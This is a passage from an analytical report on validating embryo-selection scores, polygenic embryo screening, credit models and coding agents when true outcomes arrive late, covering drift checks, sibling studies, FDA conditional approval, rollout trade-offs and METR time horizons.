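| Re-estimation as each cohort matures | The full waiting time | Any cause that began after that cohort |
| Alarm thresholds fixed beforehand | Depends on the check | Slow drift from any cause that stays below the threshold |

Input checks compare current cases with those used to validate the selector. Lenders often use the *population stability index*. It multiplies the change in each score band's share of cases by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, then sums the results across bands. Solozobov (2026) notes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that the customary alarm level of 0.2 has no theoretical basis.

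The pandemic shows how insensitive a threshold of 0.2 on the population stability index can be. Driscoll and colleagues found that the share of consumers with subprime scores fell from about 23% to 18% during that period. With two bands, subprime and everyone else, that shift produces an index of 0.015. More bands would raise the index, but probably not to 0.2.

Solozobov also tested input checks on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial drift. A combined check detected every case in which the inputs changed, but none in which only their relation to fraud changed. No check on inputs alone can detect this second kind of drift. Fraudsters exploit this when they change their methods but keep their transactions looking ordinary. Some monitoring tools instead estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities, but when the relation changes, those estimates become unreliable and are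 usually too optimistic.

A clinic can also test directly for measurement changes by scoring the same stored embryo recordings every month. If their scores change, the software has changed. This test would not detect the effect of a new camera, so the clinic should run the old and new cameras side by side for a while. Checking many image features at once can make changes harder to detect, because more dimensions require larger samples and can reduce statistical power (*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, 2025).

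The clinic tests each measure against the next outcome in the chain, comparing the image score with pregnancy, pregnancy with the 12-week check, and that check with birth. A lender does the same with the first payment, 90-day arrears, default within a year and full repayment. The lender should repeat the tests for important groups, since a proxy can pass overall and fail for one segment, as Darmon and colleagues point out. Intermediate outcomes can also be corrupted. During the first year of resumed student-loan payments, the Education Department marked loans as current once they were more than 90 days behind, so a lender that used 90-day arrears as its early warning would have seen few cases.

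The small group chosen without the score shows whether the score still adds anything. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that change the outcomes they predict, describes groups of patients who receive standard care whatever the model predicts. It notes that these groups are hard to set up in some settings, such as when a model predicts which patients will die. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a related test of whether a model's predictions affect outcomes, which involves intervening on a number of cases. An organisation can repeat this test as conditions change.

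For a lender, random approvals also solve the problem of restricted range. If the true correlation is 0.5, 120 applicants approved at random from the whole pool give a 95% interval of about 0.35 to 0.62. That is slightly narrower than the corrected interval from 400 top-scoring applicants, and it doesn't rely on the correction's assumptions. A fertility clinic can't choose embryos at random, but embryologists can choose for some patients without seeing the score. If the clinic does this for 5% of its patients, it will have 120 such transfers after a year. The interval for their birth rate will extend about 8.5 percentage points either side of the estimate, which is narrow enough to reveal a collapse in the score's value but too wide to reveal a modest decline.

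The clinic re-estimates the relation between score and birth once each monthly cohort has fully matured. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that a delay that doesn't depend on the model or the outcome only makes an estimate out of date. The estimate becomes biased when the model's decisions or the outcomes themselves affect which outcomes are visible, as when failed transfers become known first. Statistical corrections don't remove the need to wait. In Chen's simulations, the correction method PPI++ failed when a treatment's effect drifted during enrollment.

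Frequent checks also create false alarms. A clinic that tests each month's birth rate separately at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing has changed. Before monitoring starts, the clinic should write down each measure, the comparison period, how often it will check, and what it will do if a measure crosses its alarm threshold. Solozobov points to *anytime-valid* tests, which keep the total false-alarm rate at the chosen level however often the clinic checks. These tests need somewhat more data than a single planned test, so the 700 outcomes in the clinic's calculation would be a minimum.

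A shift in the inputs alone may be harmless, so it justifies an investigation but not a new model. But if the slope between score and pregnancy falls in two successive cohorts, the clinic can return to its embryologists' rankings while it looks for the cause.

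## Validating embryo selection for a child's long-run health

A clinic that monitors an image score can compare it with births within a year. Some companies also rank embryos by *polygenic scores*, sums of many small genetic effects, for diseases such as type 2 diabetes and coronary artery disease. They have done so since 2019, according to *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*. A child born from an embryo chosen today may not develop either disease until the 2070s. No direct test of the choice can finish in time to help the parents who make it, so the case for these scores rests on a chain of six claims:

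1. The score predicts disease in today's adults.
2. It also predicts which of two siblings will become ill.
3. A laboratory can read it accurately from a few cells of an embryo.
4. It works for people of the parents' ancestry.
5. It will still work in the environment where the child grows old.
6. Choosing by it does not raise the risk of another disease.

### From a genetic score to a risk

Most estimates of the benefit use the *liability threshold model*, which Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026), in *PEStimate*, built into a free online calculator. Everyone has an unobserved liability to the disease, which follows a normal distribution, and people above a threshold become ill. The score explains a share *r*² of the variation in liability. For embryo *i* of one couple:

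score = *c* + *xᵢ*

Here *c* is the average of the parents' scores, which is the same for all their embryos, and *xᵢ* depends on which of the parents' genes embryo *i* inherited. Selection can act only on *xᵢ*, whose variance is *r*²/2, half the score's variance in the population.

For type 2 diabetes, Klausner and colleagues use a lifetime risk of 19.9% and an *r*² of 0.21. The best-of-*n* formula given earlier implies that choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos lowers expected liability by 1.163 × √(0.21/2), or 0.38 standard deviations. That reduces the risk from 19.9% to about 10.4%. This modest shift nearly halves the risk because many people who get the disease are only just above the threshold. The same shift in a continuous trait such as height would be much less impressive.

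The 10.4% figure is calculated as if each of the five embryos would lead to a birth if transferred. If each has only a 50% chance, the lowest-scoring embryo often fails and the parents move on to the next, so the child's risk is about 14%. Klausner and colleagues found that all earlier models had ignored failed transfers and therefore overstated the benefit. They also proved that using the average number of births doesn't fully correct the error.

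Their worked examples show how much the benefit depends on the family and on the rule for choosing.

| Family and rule | Risk without screening | Risk with screening | Families screened per case avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parent has schizophrenia; lowest score of about four embryos | 7.95% | 6.43% | 66 |
| One child has type 1 diabetes and both parents have high scores; lowest score of five embryos | 4.45% | 2.24% | 45 |
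| Coronary disease, no known history; avoid the top 10% of scores, two possible births | 8.3% | 7.91% | 256 |

The last row has the smallest benefit partly because the parents only avoid embryos with very high scores. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the relative reduction from that rule at under 10% with current scores, compared with close to 50% for some diseases when parents pick the embryo with the lowest score.

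### Do the scores work between siblings?

As noted earlier, a score's accuracy among unrelated adults may partly reflect differences between families, such as wealth or diet, which comparing siblings removes.

Two groups published large sibling validations in 2025, and both have commercial ties. *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* (Moore, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested scores that Herasight sells to parents, covering 17 diseases. Herasight presents the paper as its own. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, 2025) lists Kian Sadeghi and Nathan Treff as authors. *Genetics testing startup Nucleus Genomics criticized for its embryo product* (Bort, 2025) names Sadeghi as the founder of Nucleus, a competitor of Herasight. Treff co-founded a third company, Genomic Prediction.

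Moore and colleagues found no drop in accuracy within families for 16 of the 17 scores. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* identifies osteoporosis as the exception. Simple comparisons of siblings would have been too imprecise for many of the diseases, because few families contain both an affected and an unaffected sibling. The researchers therefore used relatives' DNA to reconstruct missing parental scores. The part of a child's score that the parents' scores don't explain is the *xᵢ* in the formula, which chance decided at conception.

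Cordogan and colleagues tested nine scores on 40,872 siblings from 18,840 families. Eight of the scores were about as accurate within families as in the population.

But finding no clear drop doesn't prove that there is none. If the siblings in the second study had type 1 diabetes at the US rate of 0.34%, about 140 would be affected. Pairing each with a healthy sibling would estimate how often the affected one had the higher score, with a 95% interval of plus or minus about eight percentage points. That is precise enough to show that a good score works between siblings, but not to rule out a moderate loss of accuracy.

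An independent test gave a more modest result. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 74 Chinese women who had breast cancer with 110 unaffected sisters. The best score had an AUC of 0.60 (interval 0.52 to 0.68). The AUC appears to pool all the women, so most of its comparisons are between women from different families and it may not measure within-set accuracy well.

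Of the two company-linked papers, one reports absolute reductions in risk and the other reports relative reductions. Moore and colleagues estimate that if both parents have type 2 diabetes, choosing among ten embryos lowers the child's risk by 12 to 20 percentage points, depending on ancestry. Herasight describes this as a fall from 50% to between 30% and 40%. Few couples have both that history and ten embryos. Cordogan and colleagues estimate relative reductions of 27% to 67% across their nine diseases, for couples of European ancestry with five chromosomally normal embryos. The value of a relative reduction depends on how common the disease is. For type 1 diabetes, with a rate of 0.34%, even a 67% reduction would lower the risk by only 0.23 percentage points.

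Some advertised risk reductions are too high because they are based on choosing among unrelated people, whereas a couple's embryos are siblings. Genomic Prediction's online calculator estimated a 38% lower risk of type 2 diabetes from choosing among five unrelated people. Polygenic scores vary less among siblings, with a standard deviation 1/√2 (about 71%) as large, so selection reduces risk less. Herasight, a competitor, puts the reduction among siblings at about 27%. Klausner and colleagues, who are academics, make the same criticism of the calculator.

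Herasight also objected to Orchid, another competitor, for including age in its models when it reported accuracy. Older people have more disease, so age alone makes such a model look good. By Herasight's calculation, Orchid's main figure for type 2 diabetes would correspond to a score that explains 17.1% of the variation in liability, but the score itself explained about 5%. (Orchid had reported a measure without age in a footnote, and later added one for Alzheimer's disease.)

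A validation study supports only the scores it tests. Herasight says Orchid had published sibling results for six of Orchid's 12 diseases. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, Nucleus says it can also predict height, body mass index and intelligence, but the nine-disease study covers none of these.

### Reading the embryo and allowing for ancestry

Reading an embryo's DNA is probably the most reliable step in embryo selection, and researchers can check it directly by comparing the embryo's biopsy with DNA from the child who is later born. *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction* cites studies in which researchers read the necessary genes as accurately in embryos as in adults. Each method still needs its own check. Herasight, for example, reconstructs an embryo's genome from a routine chromosome test and the parents'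 full sequences, which avoids a special laboratory procedure but relies more on statistical inference.

Most of the data behind the scores come from people of European descent, and the scores become less accurate as genetic distance from that group increases. Moore and colleagues improved the results for other groups by giving more weight to genetic variants with a known biological function. Herasight acknowledges that gaps remain, particularly for people of African descent. Cordogan and colleagues report that their scores kept "significant statistical power" in non-European groups, but a statistically significant score can still be much less accurate in those groups than in Europeans.

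When a predictor loses accuracy, the benefit falls less than proportionally. In the diabetes example with five possible births, halving *r*² from 0.21 to 0.105 leaves the child's risk at 13% instead of 10.4%, so the parents would still get almost three quarters of the benefit. The greater danger is that a company promises them the full benefit without adjusting its estimates for the lost accuracy.

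### Future environments and other diseases

Nobody can yet test whether a polygenic score will still predict accurately in the environment of the 2070s. The adults in today's databases grew up with different food, work and medicine from those a child born now will have. *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* found that accuracy depends on age, sex and socio-economic status even among people of similar ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large health database. If accuracy varies that much among people living at the same time, it may well change over fifty years. Researchers could roughly estimate the change by comparing a score's accuracy in people born in the 1940s and people born in the 1960s. Better treatment could also make a disease less serious, which would reduce the benefit of selecting against it.

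The last link concerns *pleiotropy*, where one gene affects several traits. Suppose disease B affects 1% of people, half of the variation in liability to it is genetic, and embryos with a low score for disease A tend to have a slightly higher genetic liability to B, with a correlation of −0.2. Choosing the lowest of five scores for A then raises the risk of B from 1% to about 1.3%. If A is common, most parents would accept that increase, but only if someone has measured B.

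Sibling data can test whether selecting by a genetic score lowers the risk of recorded diseases. *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction*, from Genomic Prediction, found that choosing by a combined score lowered the risk of every disease tested in 11,883 sibling pairs. In the company's later study of 20 diseases, according to Herasight, the reduction between siblings was not significantly different from zero for 11 diseases, and some estimates suggested harm. Neither study can rule out effects on conditions it did not record.

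### Are sibling tests enough?

Herasight states that the technology "is ready for embryo screening" because the scores predict differences between siblings. Cordogan and colleagues also conclude that their findings support clinical use. This argument is stronger than it may first appear, because chance determines which of its parents' genes a child inherits, so comparing siblings resembles a randomised trial of high and low scores. The results are already available because the siblings are adults.

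The 2025 validations found that most of the tested scores predict differences between siblings, and *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* points out that sibling embryos have up to half the population's variance in scores. These findings make an objection from the European Society of Human Genetics look weak. BioEdge (2025) quotes the society as saying there is "no evidence" that scores can help a couple choose between embryos, because genetic variability within a family is limited.

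The American fertility society takes a broader view. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) concludes that clinics should not offer the test outside supervised research. It disputes four links:

- Accuracy in adults. ASRM says scores account for only 5% to 10% of clinical variation. This fits the figures that Klausner and colleagues use for coronary disease (5%) and schizophrenia (7%), but not type 2 diabetes (21%).
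- Ancestry, because the databases underrepresent many groups.
- The future environment, because no one can assess long-term accuracy until those decades arrive.
- Other risks, because selecting for one trait may affect others that share its genes.

ASRM also warns that relative reductions can mislead. It cites a 35% reduction for type 1 diabetes that amounts to 0.12 percentage points, or one case avoided for about every 830 families screened. The opinion cites neither of the 2025 validations, which are the best recent evidence on siblings. But its objections about the future and unmeasured harms would apply even if every sibling test had succeeded.

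Grebe, Khushf and colleagues (2023) wrote *Clinical utility of polygenic risk scores for embryo selection* for the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, which ASRM lists among the bodies that consider clinical use premature. The college is concerned with *clinical utility*, meaning whether using the score improves health. That depends on the whole chain, so evidence for one link can't establish it. The question doesn't arise in practice in the UK, because the regulator permits embryo testing only for single-gene conditions and chromosome problems (Progress Educational Trust, *Polygenic scores and PGT-P*).

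Sibling tests are good evidence that a score separates higher-risk from lower-risk embryos, and a company that sells a score without one has skipped an available check. But these tests do not evaluate the whole selection process, which also involves a biopsy, failed transfers and a child who will live decades later than the people in the data. In Wang and colleagues' simulation of 310 treatment cycles, choosing by the breast cancer score instead of appearance lowered the chosen embryo's score by 12 percentile points. They call this a surrogate outcome and claim no clinical benefit.

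### A trial that could finish in 20 years

For some diseases, a randomised trial would be small but slow. If screening lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes from 19.9% to 14%, a trial with about 700 children in each group would have 80% power at the 5% significance level, but the result would take more than 50 years.

Type 1 diabetes is a better candidate because it often starts in childhood. It is so rare in the general population that detecting ASRM's 0.12-point reduction would take about 30,000 children per group. But in families like the one in the second row of the earlier table, where a child already has the disease and both parents have high scores, detecting the predicted fall from 4.45% to 2.24% would take only about 1,000 per group. The trial would randomise couples who were having IVF anyway and follow the children for perhaps 20 years. It would directly test embryo selection for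 one disease, but success would not show that scores for heart disease or cancer work equally well.

### Children born after image-based selection

Image models such as iDAScore could affect a child's later health by changing which child is born, even though they are not meant to predict it. For example, a model that gives fast-growing embryos higher scores might favour embryos that become heavier babies. It might also favour boys, since male embryos may develop slightly faster.

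The trials described earlier offer little evidence about children's long-run health. LOTUS did not include live birth as an endpoint, and only 212 women in the model group of the iDAScore trial had a live birth. If a condition occurs in none of *n* children, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. Even if none of 212 children had the condition, its true rate could therefore be as high as 1.4%. The chromosome-test study by Gill and colleagues looked at newborns, but it didn't evaluate an image model.

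Detecting a rare harm would require a registry. The table shows how many children the registry would need in each of two equal groups, one from embryos the model chose and one from embryos that embryologists chose, again with 80% power.

| Change to detect | Embryologists | Model | Children per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| More boys | 51% | 54% | 4,350 |
| More major birth defects | 3% | 4% | 5,300 |
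| A rare childhood disease doubles | 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| The disease doubles only where the selectors disagree | 0.1% | 0.13% | 165,000 |

The last row is the most realistic for a rare disease. If the selectors choose the same embryo for two thirds of patients, roughly as in the iDAScore trial, doubling the disease risk among the remaining patients raises the overall disease rate by only a third.

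Suppose a clinic network has 8,000 births a year from first transfers and assigns half its patients to each selector. In less than a year and a half, it would have enough births to check for birth defects, but it would need about 41 years of births for the disease in the last row. If it randomised only the patients for whom the selectors disagree and compared their children, it would need about 18 years. If doctors usually diagnose the disease by the age of ten, the result would come ten years after the last of those births.

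A national registry could accumulate births faster than a randomised trial, but researchers would have to account for differences between clinics that use AI and those that don't. Patients at clinics that use AI may be older or richer, or more likely to have frozen transfers. Comparing full siblings whose embryos had different scores would remove some of these differences.

The registry should record the model's version, every embryo's score and each selector's choice, since clinics can't reliably reconstruct these years later. It should also follow the children through national health records, with their parents' consent, rather than through questionnaires, because parents of sick children may be more or less likely to reply than parents of healthy ones, which would bias the result.

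## Deciding whether to deploy before the outcome is known

Even a large clinic network would need decades of births to detect a rare harm from image-based selection. Clinics, lenders and software teams therefore rely on proxies when deciding to adopt selectors, and some fields have records of how often decisions based on proxies were right. The record is good for small website changes and much worse for cancer drugs.

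### Online platforms: two weeks against two months

Large online platforms run thousands of randomised experiments a year. Most last between three days and three months, although the companies care about results over quarters or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities concluded about this practice at a workshop.

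Most of the experts did not think it common for a change that looks good early to prove harmful later, or the reverse. Netflix researchers checked 200 tests and found that the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The size of an effect is less stable than its direction. At Pandora, a music service, the effect of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

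In a few areas, a change's long-term effect can reverse its short-term one. These include pricing, games that charge players aggressively, and changes to content quality. Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users with fewer of its quality filters. The filters against clickbait and advertising farms mattered most. These users were more active than others by most measures after one month, but less active after two years. A team that judged the filters by one month of activity would have removed them.

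The 95% figure is a poor guide for a new selector. Two weeks of viewing are part of two months of viewing, whereas a pregnancy test and a birth are different events months apart. Sigerson and colleagues note that the early version of a measure can work badly for infrequent, one-time events, such as births and defaults, and for radical changes to a product. Replacing embryologists' rankings with a model's is a larger change than most website tests make. The Facebook exception may be more relevant here than the 95% figure, because a program that ranks posts is itself a selector, and Facebook had changed what it chose.

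The long-run records are also unrepresentative. Platforms usually end ordinary experiments early if the effect is very large in either direction, so few obviously bad changes run long enough to show their later effects. The experts agreed that reversals are rare, but that systematic public evidence for this is scarce.

Economists have tested the surrogate index over longer periods, on nine randomised trials in development economics. It underestimated positive long-run effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever prediction method they used, so a positive estimate from the index may be cautious. But if the index shrinks all effects towards zero, it will also make harms look smaller. The bias did not depend on how accurately the index predicted outcomes in the historical data, so a team can't rule it out by having a good prediction model. The index's standard errors were about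 half as large as those from the actual long-run results.

### CAST: a better proxy and more deaths

In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, because patients with many extra beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Researchers first gave each patient a drug and then randomised only those whose extra beats it suppressed, so everyone they compared had already improved on the proxy, the number of extra beats.

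According to the final report on encainide and flecainide, published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took either drug died over an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo (3.5%). Extra heartbeats predicted death and the drugs reduced them, but the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

### Cancer drugs approved on a proxy

Since 1992 the FDA, the American drug regulator, has been able to grant *accelerated approval* to a drug for a serious condition if a proxy, such as a shrinking tumour, is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the FDA decides the trial has verified the benefit, it converts the approval to a regular one. Each approval covers one *indication*, one use of a drug, so the same drug can appear several times in the counts.

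The FDA's *Ongoing* list contained 56 unconfirmed cancer indications in July 2026, and the FDA's *Withdrawn* list contained 31 in May. IntuitionLabs, a software company, reports that the FDA has verified another 125. Together these make 212 indications. (Du, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, count 230 by August 2025, so the three lists may not be complete.)

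Two studies followed fixed groups of drug approvals. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) traced 90 indications from 2012–2020 up to November 2024. The other followed 46 drugs approved in 2013–2017 for more than five years, according to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024).

| Approvals counted | What "confirmed" means | Share confirmed |
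|---|---|---|
| All 212 on the three lists | FDA verified a benefit | 59% |
| The 156 of these that are settled | FDA verified a benefit | 80% |
| 90 indications (Naci and colleagues) | FDA verified a benefit | 57% |
| The same 90 | A randomised trial showed longer survival | 30% |
| 46 drugs (AACR) | Clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial | 43% |

The 80% is probably too high because it leaves out open cases. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the most beneficial drugs tend to finish their confirmatory trials soonest, so the drugs in open cases are probably less beneficial than average. The 57% counts all 23 open cases in that group as unconfirmed, and would rise to 82% if they all succeeded.

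Verified benefit differs from longer survival because the FDA often accepts a second proxy as confirmation. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu and Kesselheim examined 48 conversions from accelerated to regular approval. Nineteen relied on survival, 21 on the time before the cancer grew or the patient died, and seven on tumour response. The FDA granted the remaining conversion despite a negative confirmatory trial.

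### Conditional approval, step by step

The FDA's procedure is still a useful model for a selector, because it allows early use on stated conditions.

1. **Provisional use.** The FDA approves the drug for a defined group of patients on the strength of the proxy. A clinic could likewise approve a model for first transfers in women under 42 and nobody else.
2. **A study already under way.** In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that the confirmatory trial start before approval. Under draft guidance from 2025, patients must generally have begun to enrol, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is "Underway"*. The FDA had already refused a cancer drug, odronextamab, over enrolment in March 2024, as BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’* reports.
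3. **Dates.** The FDA sets the conditions no later than the day of approval, and these may include enrolment targets and milestones, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The agency won't consider accelerated approval if an adequate trial isn't feasible. By that standard, a polygenic score for a disease of old age would probably not qualify.
4. **A trigger for withdrawal.** The FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails to verify the benefit. It can also do so if the company doesn't pursue the trial with due diligence, as FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough* (2025) explains.

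### Where the procedure has failed

*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* identifies three recurring weaknesses: late trials, confirmation on another proxy, and slow withdrawal. The FDA's own lists show all three.

By July 2026, 18 of the 56 open indications had passed the original due date for their final report, though the list does not show revised deadlines. The FDA approved Folotyn, a lymphoma drug, in September 2009 and expected the final report by June 2017, but the indication is still unconfirmed. The study required for Breyanzi, a cell therapy, in one group of leukaemia patients has 50 patients and no control group, and it measures tumour response again. Such a study can show that the response lasts, but not that patients live longer.

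Among the 31 withdrawn indications, the median time from approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years and the longest was more than 12, so ineffective drugs can reach many people. Naci and colleagues estimate that 17% of the 178,708 older Americans who got early access received a drug for a use later withdrawn. Breast-cancer indications without a survival benefit took an average of 36 months to reach conversion or withdrawal, compared with 16 months for those with one, so most patients with early access to a breast-cancer drug got one that did not extend life.

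Early access also added an estimated 76,164 years of life, although three approvals accounted for 68% of these. The extra cost to Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, was about $263,000 per year of life gained. That figure fell to about $179,000 when Naci and colleagues capped early access in their analysis at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial.

A low withdrawal rate is not evidence that a regulator chose well. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* reports that two of 26 cancer medicines with conditional approval in the European Union had lost it by March 2025. China had withdrawn two of the 105 cancer approvals it based on trials without a control group, but Du and colleagues found that 78 were still awaiting verification.

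### A decision about 20,000 transfers

Suppose a clinic network makes 20,000 first transfers a year and has a new model that selects embryos that lead to more pregnancies than those its embryologists select. The network estimates an 80% chance that births will also increase. If they do, the model adds one percentage point to the birth rate, or 200 births a year. If pregnancy turns out to be a misleading proxy, the model lowers the rate by two points, or 400 births a year. The network expects to replace the model after five years.

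- The expected gain from using the model now is 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 400, or 80 births a year.
- The loss if the proxy misleads is 400 births a year, for as long as nobody notices.
- Waiting for a study takes about two years: one year of transfers, nine months for the last births, and time for analysis. If the model is good, waiting costs 400 births.

A partial rollout changes all three figures. The network runs both selectors on every patient and randomly assigns some patients to the new one. After two years, it compares births among patients for whom the selectors made different picks, then uses the better selector for everyone in the remaining three years. The table's middle three columns cover only the first two years.

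| Patients on the new model in years 1–2 | Births gained if the proxy is right | Births lost if it misleads | Births given up by waiting, if the proxy is right | Expected gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; another network runs the study | 0 | 0 | 400 | 480 |
| 10% | 40 | 80 | 360 | 496 |
| 50% | 200 | 400 | 200 | 560 |
| 90% | 360 | 720 | 40 | 624 |
| Everyone, with no comparison | 400 | 800 | 0 | 400 |

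A full rollout has the lowest expected gain because it leaves no comparison group. The network never finds out whether the model works, so it uses the model for five years regardless. Keeping one patient in ten on the old selector is expected to reduce births by 16 in the first two years but raise the five-year total by 224.

The final column assumes that the study gives the right answer. If the selectors disagree for a third of patients, the study has to distinguish new picks that are three points better from new picks that are six points worse. With the cutoff halfway between, at 1.5 points worse, one year of transfers is enough to tell them apart about 99% of the time, even when one of the selectors is used for only a tenth of patients. The true effect could also lie between those two values, which is a reason to keep a small comparison group after the decision.

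The result depends heavily on the 80% chance that the proxy is right. Using the model before the study's results are in has a positive expected gain only if that chance is above two thirds. At 60%, a year of full use loses an expected 40 births. In that case, the network should choose the smallest rollout that can still test whether the proxy is right, unless someone else is already running the study. If the network considers a lost birth twice as bad as a gained one is good, the chance has to be above 80%.

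Nobody can calculate that chance from the proxy alone. None of the embryo-selector trials described earlier showed an increase in births, so a cautious network would start with a tenth of its patients. It could expand to half if checks at 12 weeks of pregnancy show no excess of miscarriages, and to nine tenths once the first year's birth results are complete and favourable.

Stopping works less well in the other two cases. A lender that abandons a bad model after two years still holds the loans approved with it, some with almost five years to run, so its losses continue. A software team can review an agent's past changes only if it recorded which ones the agent made.

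### Dutch and British fertility clinics

Van Blarikom and Perrotta (2026) compared how clinics, newspapers and professional publications in the Netherlands and the UK discuss AI in IVF. Van Blarikom summarises the study for King's Global Affairs. The countries differ first in how IVF is funded. Dutch basic insurance covers the first three cycles for each ongoing pregnancy. Insured care must be proven effective, and clinics may not charge patients for unproven extras. In the UK, patients paid privately for about three quarters of cycles in 2023, and nobody regulates the prices.

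Most Dutch clinics are cautious about AI, and many direct patients to the large Dutch trial in which time-lapse selection did not raise pregnancy rates. One university centre pays for its own research on AI. Clinics owned by an international chain complain that the Dutch system is too rigid.

One British group charges £995 a cycle for an AI tool it developed. Its evidence comes from retrospective studies by its own staff, which show only a marginal gain. If that gain were one percentage point, patients would pay about £99,500 for each additional birth. The British regulator's current rating is that time-lapse imaging does not change a patient's results, with or without AI, but most British clinic websites in the study still displayed an older, more favourable rating.

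Neither country's approach is conditional approval. British clinics can sell a selector with no confirmatory study, no deadline and no trigger for withdrawal. The Dutch rule protects patients from paying for an unproven tool, but it could delay a good one unless someone else pays for the trial. Dutch success rates are no lower than British ones, which suggests that caution has done Dutch patients little harm so far, although success rates also depend on who gets treated.

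### What American bank regulators expect

In April 2026 three American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC, replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance covers comparing predictions with outcomes but sets no enforceable standards, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators also rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

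The recommended comparison is called *outcomes analysis*. Domino Data Lab, a software vendor, describes it as checking a model's outputs against real results, for example by backtesting, and says the bank chooses the method. How often the bank monitors the model depends on the risk, with no annual default. A lender must therefore decide how to treat loans that are too young to judge, and a poor choice can make a new model look safe.

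The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines as critical analysis by objective experts who assess the risk and bring about changes. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. It covers a conventional credit score, for example, but not an AI agent that approves loans.

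### A one-page evidence file

Anyone who deploys a selector before its true outcome is known should be able to produce a page like the one below, which is filled in for the invented clinic network.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Selector | Model version 3, for first transfers only |
| Replaces | The embryologists' ranking; the picks differ for a third of patients |
| True outcome | Live birth from the first transfer |
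| Proxy | Heartbeat on a scan at seven to nine weeks |
| Evidence for the proxy | Every past comparison with both pregnancies and births, and how many agreed in direction |
| Missing outcomes | No results for embryos that only the model would have chosen; worst-case range attached |
| Expected effect | 80% chance of 200 more births a year at full use, 20% chance of 400 fewer; who set these figures, and why |
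| Rollout | One patient in ten, assigned at random, from January 2027 |
| Confirmatory study | Enrolling now; about 670 women to receive the model's pick, where it differs, by December 2027 |
| Decision date | 31 December 2028; if there is no result by then, the network returns to the old ranking |
| Withdrawal trigger | Birth rate more than 1.5 points lower with the model's picks, where the two differ |
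| Who can stop it | A named reviewer who did not build or buy the model |
| Patients | Told that the benefit is unproven; no extra charge before the decision date |
| Still unknown | The children's long-run health; registry follow-up with parents' consent |

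## What early scores reveal about an agent's later results

A software team filling in the same page for a coding agent would have little to enter under "Evidence for the proxy". Developers publish many scores for agents, but most show only whether the agent finished a task. Few researchers have checked later how the work turned out.

### Long work and late outcomes

People call a task "long-horizon" either because the work takes a long time or because its consequences come late. A task can have one of these features without the other.

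| | Result clear at once | Result clear much later |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of work | Correcting a formula that a test checks | Choosing a database for a new product |
| Days or weeks of work | Writing a proof that a program can check | Designing a payments system |

An agent can choose a database in ten minutes, and the choice may look fine for two years, until the product has a hundred times as many customers and moving the data takes months. A mathematical proof, by contrast, may take a week to write, but a proof checker can confirm it almost immediately.

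Research on agents mostly uses the first meaning. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it. Choosing a database has a short horizon by that definition. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the second meaning. It distinguishes work that ends at delivery from work that stays open because other people must approve it or later events force the agent to return to it. But a decision can have late consequences even if the agent never returns to it.

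### How METR measures long work

The best-known measure of long work is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calculates in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The agent attempts each task, usually six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each human completion time.
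4. The 50% time horizon is the completion time at which that chance is one half.

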